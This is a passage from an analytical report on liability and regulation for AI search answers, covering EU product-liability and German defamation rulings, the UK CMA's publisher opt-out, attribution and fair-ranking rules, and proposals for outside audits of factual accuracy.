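The main obstacle is that the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to apply grated horseradish for pain and leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the physical newspaper.

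A provider would say a wrong answer is also just bad advice. A patient could reply that the answer came from a defect in the software, such as a step that cuts warnings out of pages before the model reads them. That argument seems stronger than the newspaper reader's, because the product is the software that writes the answers, not just the material that carries them. But courts haven't tested it, and they could decide that the exclusion for information covers anything the software writes.

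An American court faced a similar choice in 1991. Two people had needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. The court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents, but it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. An AI answer about a drug dose could resemble either the book or the charts.

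Even if the directive applies, the patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The new rules help by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. In technically complex cases, courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the patient shows this is likely. The patient would still need some evidence of having acted on the answer and of what it said, which is difficult when the answer changes from one search to the next. A company can't use a disclaimer to avoid liability, but a warning could affect how much safety people are entitled to expect.

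The December 2026 date also leaves room for argument, because Google launched AI Overviews long before then and keeps changing them. A new model might count as a substantial modification that brings the product under the new rules, while a small update might not.

### Disclaimers and complaints

A disclaimer helped OpenAI because the only person who read the false answer had taken the disclaimer seriously. It is a weaker defense for an answer that appears by default above the results of millions of ordinary searches. A general warning that AI can make mistakes also doesn't help readers work out which sentence to doubt. If it were enough to avoid liability, every provider could add one and would have less reason to improve its answers. A specific warning, such as "no source we found connects these two companies", would be much more useful, but a system able to produce it could leave out the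 claim instead.

Requiring providers to act on complaints is a reasonable compromise, since a person usually knows whether they have a criminal conviction and can point the company to the right facts. This duty may also matter more in practice than whose statement the answer is. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) makes this point about the Munich ruling, under which providers may have to compare an answer with its sources even when a complaint doesn't reveal an obvious violation.

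But a complaint comes only after people have seen the answer, and the person it harms may find out after everyone else. The doctor in Aachen learned about the false answer from a colleague. Correcting one version of an answer may leave others in place, since a slightly different query can bring the claim back. Complaints also do little to correct errors about medicine or tax, because the people at risk don't know the answer is wrong.

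### Better answers or fewer answers

Liability gives a provider a financial reason to check claims before showing them. Checking the claim against the linked pages could have caught the Munich error, since none of them supported the connection. At present, much of the harm from a false accusation falls on the victim, who has no control over the software.

Liability could make it cheaper for providers to say nothing. In an invented example, people search for a small firm 1,000 times a month, and each AI answer earns the provider two cents, for a total of $240 a year. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a false accusation that costs $500,000, the expected loss is $500, and the provider is better off not answering. If the provider is liable only when it ignores a complaint, and it resolves nine out of ten complaints in time, the expected loss falls to $50 and the answer is worth keeping.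 Famous people and large companies attract far more searches, so answers about them could more easily cover the cost of checking.

Showing no AI answer would do limited harm if the ordinary links remained, as the Munich court pointed out, and would be better than a false accusation. The greater danger is losing accurate warnings. A firm that cheats its customers has every reason to complain about an AI answer that mentions the cheating, and a cautious provider may delete the answer without investigating. Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

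There is some evidence of both responses. Google reacted to criticism of its liver-test answers by removing two of them. In the Munich case, it eventually showed an answer with a warning not to confuse the two companies instead. That was more useful to the publisher than no answer, because someone worried about the scam would learn that they had the wrong firm.

### When the source itself is false

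The plaintiffs in Munich, Aachen and Minnesota complained about much the same error, in which an AI answer attributed real events involving one person or company to another. The answer could therefore be false even if its sources were accurate. The case for holding the provider responsible for such errors is strong, because only the provider can correct them, and it can find them by checking whether the sources name the right person or company.

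Suppose instead that a newspaper wrongly reports that a doctor was convicted of a crime, and an AI answer repeats the report accurately. The doctor can sue the newspaper. The AI provider couldn't find the mistake by comparing the answer with its source, so it would have to check whether the doctor was convicted. Making the provider liable as soon as the answer appears therefore seems too strict, and requiring it to act after a well-supported complaint seems fairer. In the United States, Section 230 is also most likely to protect the provider in cases like this.

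The Munich ruling is stricter on providers. Some of the banned claims, for example that the shop ignored letters and never answered the phone, may have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had made these claims its own by rewording them. Because the claims could seriously damage the business, Google had to show that they were true, and anonymous reviews weren't enough. Google also hadn't shown that it had checked the claims in any way.

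This part of the ruling is harder to defend than the part about invented connections. Google can't find out whether a shop answered its phone last March, and customers have good reason to want a summary of complaints. Requiring proof of each complaint could remove honest criticism along with lies.

But the Overview stated these complaints as facts. Google can check that several reviewers wrote that nobody answered the phone, but not whether the company can be reached by phone. A summary that says the company can't be reached adds certainty that the reviews don't provide, so it isn't really faithful to them. Attributing the claim to reviewers would at least tell readers that the evidence is a handful of anonymous reviews. It would not excuse every repeated accusation, because the law often holds people responsible for passing on a lie even when they name its source.

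## Rules on attribution and publishers' control

Since December 3, 2026, Google has had a legal duty in the UK to credit the pages behind its AI search answers clearly and accurately, and to let publishers keep their pages out of those answers. The lawsuits in the previous section began with people or companies who said a false answer had harmed them, but this duty applies whether or not an answer does harm. The duty comes from competition law. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google alone. The CMA imposed the first of these rules, the publisher conduct requirement, on June 3, 2026.

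The rule protects anyone who puts content on the web, in any country, but only in answers shown to people in the UK. The legal text is in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* describe what the CMA expects, though Google may take a different approach if it can show that it still complies.

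### Opting out

Google uses the same crawler to collect pages for ordinary search and for AI answers. Previously, a publisher could stay out of AI Overviews only by also restricting its snippets in ordinary results or by leaving Google altogether. Google must now let publishers withhold their pages from both grounding and training, including fine-tuning, in which a company adjusts an existing model with further examples.

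No single switch covers everything, as PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains.

| Control | What it keeps a site out of |
|---|---|
| Search generative AI setting | AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's mobile feed |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI |
| noindex | Google Search as a whole |

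The CMA also expects Google-Extended to stop Google from using pages to train the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode. A newspaper that wants to stay in the ordinary results but out of Google's AI therefore needs the first two controls.

Opting out doesn't prevent every use of a publisher's work. Google doesn't have to remove pages it has already used in training. It can't pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it can take the same pages from open-source datasets whose contents were obtained legally. Publishers including the *Financial Times* objected that the legality of such datasets is often disputed, according to the CMA's decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). The rule also doesn't stop Google from using another site's rewrite of the same story, so the facts may still appear in an answer with a link to that other site.

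Google must offer the grounding control for individual directories of a site and, from March 3, 2027, for individual pages. A newspaper could then withhold an expensive investigation but keep its recipes available for grounding. Google argued that page-level control would require it to recrawl pages constantly and would give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA had seen no evidence that page-level control would require more crawling, and noted that Google already offers similarly fine-grained controls for other purposes.

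Google began testing the opt-out setting with some UK sites in June, as it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. The setting was available worldwide by September 1, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Schwartz's *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (2026) reports that in October Google added an explanation of when the setting for part of a site overrides the setting for the whole. This suggests that publishers can already give one directory a different setting by registering it separately.

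Google also plans to support a shared signal in 2027 that would let a site refuse AI training by several companies at once, according to *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). The signal would go in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may collect. It would cover training only, so a site would still need the separate setting to stay out of AI Overviews.

### No penalty in ordinary results

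Google may not penalise a site for opting out by ranking it lower in ordinary results or removing features such as snippets. Under the CMA's notes, this covers ranking signals and display changes meant to disadvantage such sites. The CMA accepts that Google may not be able to control every indirect effect. For example, Google's ranking uses records of what people click, so a site whose traffic changes after it opts out might move up or down without anyone intending it. Google may still promote the benefits of staying in and negotiate deals with publishers over their use of the controls.

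The protection covers search results outside the AI features, and that limit could matter a great deal for news. Search Engine Journal reported that boxes of Top Stories headlines had begun to appear inside some AI Overviews, so a publisher that opts out might lose its place in them. Google hasn't confirmed this. If it is true, the ban on penalties may not help, because the lost headline would have been inside an AI feature.

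### What the new click data can show

Publishers need to know how many readers AI answers send them before they can sensibly decide whether to opt out. The CMA therefore expects Google to report how often a publisher's links appear in AI features, how many clicks they get, and the click-through rate (clicks divided by appearances). Google must also let publishers identify visits from AI features, so they can see from their own records whether those readers stay, subscribe or leave at once.

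*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports that showed only appearances, for a limited group of sites. Google began adding clicks and click-through rates on December 1, two days before the deadline. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's claim that its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". Two billion clicks a week would average less than one for each of the 2.5 billion monthly users Google reports for AI Overviews.

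Google added that half of the sites with daily appearances in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, found that this was not true of most of the sites checked. Between the two periods compared, AI appearances rose on every site but click-through rates fell on most. Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, points out that these sites aren't a fair sample.

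Neither result measures the visits that publishers have lost. A link in an AI Overview can have a good click-through rate even if the same search without an Overview would have brought the site more readers. The reports also combine AI Overviews with AI Mode. Many publishers had asked for separate figures, but Google told the CMA that the two increasingly work as one product, and the regulator didn't require them.

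### What "reasonable steps" leaves open

Google must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that AI answers attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach it. In doing so, it may consider the user's experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources. The rule doesn't set a minimum number of links, specify where they should go or require one for each claim.

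The CMA originally proposed "sufficient" attribution, and many publishers wanted "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google replied that it already had good reason to credit its sources. It also objected to draft guidance about sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, saying it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable pages. The CMA dropped that phrase, partly because it is technically hard to tell which sources contributed most. Links to pages that support an answer can therefore satisfy the final rule, even if the model took its information from elsewhere.

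The word "accurately" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the citation names the right publisher or that the linked page contains the claim. An AI Overview might correctly link to the *Guardian* beside a statement that the *Guardian* never made. This would be accurate in the first sense, but it would mislead the reader and could damage the newspaper. The CMA's stated aim of letting users test whether an answer is true favors the second sense, although the regulator hasn't set an acceptable error rate. A company that checks every claim carefully and one that runs a quick automatic check could both argue that they took reasonable steps.

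To see whether the attribution rule works, the CMA may look at how often AI answers include links and how many they include, or at evidence of how much people trust the answers. Both are poor measures of accuracy. A system can add links that don't support its claims, and in the experiments described earlier, links raised trust even when some of them were bad. The share of claims that the linked pages support would be a much better measure.

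So far, Google has added more links inside its answers and, in November, published its account of how it selects them. It has also tested AI Overviews without source cards, which the rule allows as long as attribution stays clear. The rule is too new to have an enforcement record.

### Explaining factuality without publishing an error rate

Google must publicly explain how it ensures and measures the factuality of its AI answers, including how it deals with errors, but it doesn't have to publish the results. The CMA had proposed factuality metrics in its draft notes but removed them after Google objected. Google said the figures would reveal sensitive information to rivals and be useless to publishers, except to "bad actors" trying to game its systems.

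The CMA gave three reasons for removing the metrics: AI answers can't always be completely accurate, figures from Google alone could put it at an unfair disadvantage, and there was no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. The second reason has some merit. If Google reported that 5% of its claims were wrong, readers might switch to a rival that got 10% wrong but didn't report it. The third is weaker. It is hard to tell which service is less accurate without comparable measurements from the companies, so the lack of evidence is a reason to collect it.

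Google may leave out commercial details if disclosing them could significantly harm its legitimate interests, but it has to tell the CMA what it has omitted and why. It can't withhold information solely because it might persuade publishers to opt out.

Publishers also wanted a formal process for correcting attribution errors. The CMA thought this would be too burdensome, because Google might have to handle complaints from a large share of several billion websites. It also noted that users can already give an answer a thumbs down. The rule requires Google to explain how publishers can report wrong or missing attribution, according to the summary in the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement*. But a publisher that reports an error has no right to a correction and may have to withdraw the page instead.

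### The fair ranking requirement

The fair ranking requirement dates from June 17 and takes effect on December 17. The CMA's second *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to use objective criteria when ranking the unpaid results inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, and when ranking ordinary results relative to the AI features. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has opted out of its AI or has exercised legal rights against it.

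The rule applies to results and doesn't cover how the model weighs the retrieved passages or what it writes. A health agency's page could rank first by objective criteria and still have little influence on the answer. Objective criteria may also be poor measures of reliability. Ranking pages by their number of incoming links would be objective, but it would favor popular sites over accurate ones.

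Google must also give 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that Google can explain. If at least 50 publishers send feedback within 30 business days of a change, Google must pass the details to the CMA.

Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* reported that the Professional Publishers Association welcomed the rule but criticized an exemption of up to six months for new features. The exemption suspends only Google's duty to treat its own products the same as competitors' products, so during a test Google still can't penalize a publisher for opting out. But six months is a long time for a product that Google redesigns several times a year.

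### The European Commission's investigation

In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content. It is examining whether Google used publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment and without letting them refuse, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. Fortune (2025) reported that it is also examining whether Google trains its models on YouTube videos on similar terms while barring rival developers from using them. Google replied that the case could stifle innovation in a highly competitive market.

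The investigation still appears to be open a year later, with no sign of a decision and no legal deadline for one. The worldwide opt-out setting may answer part of the complaint about refusal, at least for the future. It doesn't settle whether Google should have paid for the pages it used, or the questions about YouTube.

### Advertising and the incentive to write

About half of the pages cited in AI Overviews carry display advertising, which earns money only when someone opens the page. When readers get the answer from Google instead of visiting the page, the site loses that revenue, even if Google credits it perfectly.

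Suppose a cooking site has a carefully researched page on storing rice that gets 20,000 visits a month from Google and earns $10 per thousand visits, or $200 a month. If AI Overviews cut those visits by 38%, as in the experiment described earlier, the page would earn $124. If keeping it up to date costs $150 a month, it would no longer be worth maintaining. The dollar figures are invented, and a real site would also count visits from elsewhere.

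The loss would hurt some publishers more than others. A health agency is publicly funded, and its advice is just as useful when people read it in an AI Overview. A company selling supplements may be happy for an AI answer to repeat its claims without a click, because it makes its money from the product. News sites, specialist magazines and independent reviewers depend much more on visits. If their income falls, official pages and marketing may remain on the web while much of the independent writing that could check them disappears.

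That prediction is plausible, but no study described here has measured it. Many ad-funded pages are poor, and some exist only to catch search traffic, so losing them would do no harm. The CMA expects its rule to support the production of good content, and says the possible benefits are very large but hard to quantify precisely.

### If reliable publishers leave

Opting out could make the answers worse if the publishers that leave are better than the ones that stay. If a subject has r reliable pages and u unreliable ones, and a share w of the reliable pages opts out, the reliable share of what remains is

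r(1 − w) / (r(1 − w) + u)

If a system has eight reliable pages and two unreliable ones to draw on, 80% are reliable. If publishers withdraw half of the reliable pages, that share falls to 67%. With two of each, it falls from 50% to 33%. These figures assume that the system reads every page and that no unreliable page is withdrawn. On a subject with hundreds of good pages, others would replace the withdrawn ones, and readers might notice no difference. The risk is greatest on subjects with few good sources, where the system is already most likely to read a planted or promotional page.

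Reliable publishers seem likely to opt out first, because people who invent rankings or spread propaganda want to appear in AI answers. The study mentioned earlier found that reputable news sites were already more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers.

The CMA considered a similar problem when it extended the controls to training. It accepted that withdrawals could affect quality but didn't expect a significant effect, because Google has a huge index and could pay for content it needs. This is more reassuring for common subjects than for a local scandal that only one newspaper has investigated, because a large index doesn't help if nobody else has reported the story.

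Most publishers may stay in anyway. If one newspaper opts out, Google can write much the same answer from its rivals, so the newspaper loses its link and wins back few readers. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out as a test. Clicks on its ordinary listings may have risen as a result, and one site is not enough to generalize from, but few businesses would lightly risk a fifth of their search traffic.

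A weakness of the opt-out remedy is that it gives publishers bargaining power only if enough of them can credibly threaten to leave, and the threat works because the answers would be worse without them. Payment could resolve this by giving good publishers a reason to stay.

### Payment and a separate crawler

Some responses to the CMA's consultation suggested that publishers may feel unable to opt out in practice because AI Overviews are so prominent. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, and the consumer group Which? called for faster work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA had said in January, in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), that it would wait 12 months before deciding on this. By June it was prepared to act sooner if necessary, partly because Google had just announced more AI in Search.

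Among the respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued that an opt-out would be ineffective and proposed mandatory licensing, which would require Google to pay for the content. They cited the EU's copyright directive, which gave publishers a right to refuse or charge but, they said, left them too weak to use it. By contrast, the International Center for Law & Economics warned of two tiers of obligations, because Google would need publishers' effective consent to use their pages while its AI rivals faced only general copyright law. Google objected to publishers' demands for separate controls for training and grounding outside search. It called this free-riding, since publishers could keep the traffic from AI answers but refuse to help train the models that write them.

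Many publishers and the internet company Cloudflare would prefer Google to use one crawler for search and another for AI. They could then block the AI crawler themselves instead of trusting Google to respect a setting. The CMA judged this about as effective as better controls but much more expensive, because a second crawl of the whole web would add a small cost for a vast number of sites. It also pointed out that separate crawlers wouldn't remove the need for trust. Google could still pass a page from one system to the other internally, and only someone who could inspect those systems would know.

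### Access for outside auditors

Several publishers asked for an initial independent audit to establish how Google was using their content before the rule took effect. Google called third-party audits inefficient and disproportionate, and the CMA decided against requiring one. It will rely on reports from Google, every six months in the first year and then annually if there are no problems. The CMA can demand further information or commission an expert report if it has concerns, and it expects Google to publish at least a summary of its own reports.

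These reports can show the CMA whether the controls work and how many publishers use them. They may not show how often AI answers misrepresent their sources, because the CMA dropped the factuality metrics. Outsiders have to estimate that rate by running searches and collecting the cited pages themselves, often after the pages have changed. They also can't see which pages the model read but didn't cite.

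An auditor could do useful work with quite limited access. They would need a random sample of real answers, the text the model received and the passages behind each link, all saved when the answer was produced. If about 11% of claims lack support, checking one claim in each of 3,800 randomly chosen answers would estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. The auditor wouldn't need the ranking formula, so spammers would learn little from the results.

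Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because real searches can include illnesses, names and addresses. Google cites privacy as its reason for showing site owners groups of queries instead of individual ones. Auditors could work on Google's premises, remove identifying details and publish only totals. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from very large search engines to study risks such as threats to public health.

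Running the same audit on ChatGPT, Perplexity and Copilot would address the CMA's worry about singling out Google. The CMA's search rules apply only to Google, so the other companies would have to volunteer for the audit, or a different law would have to require it.
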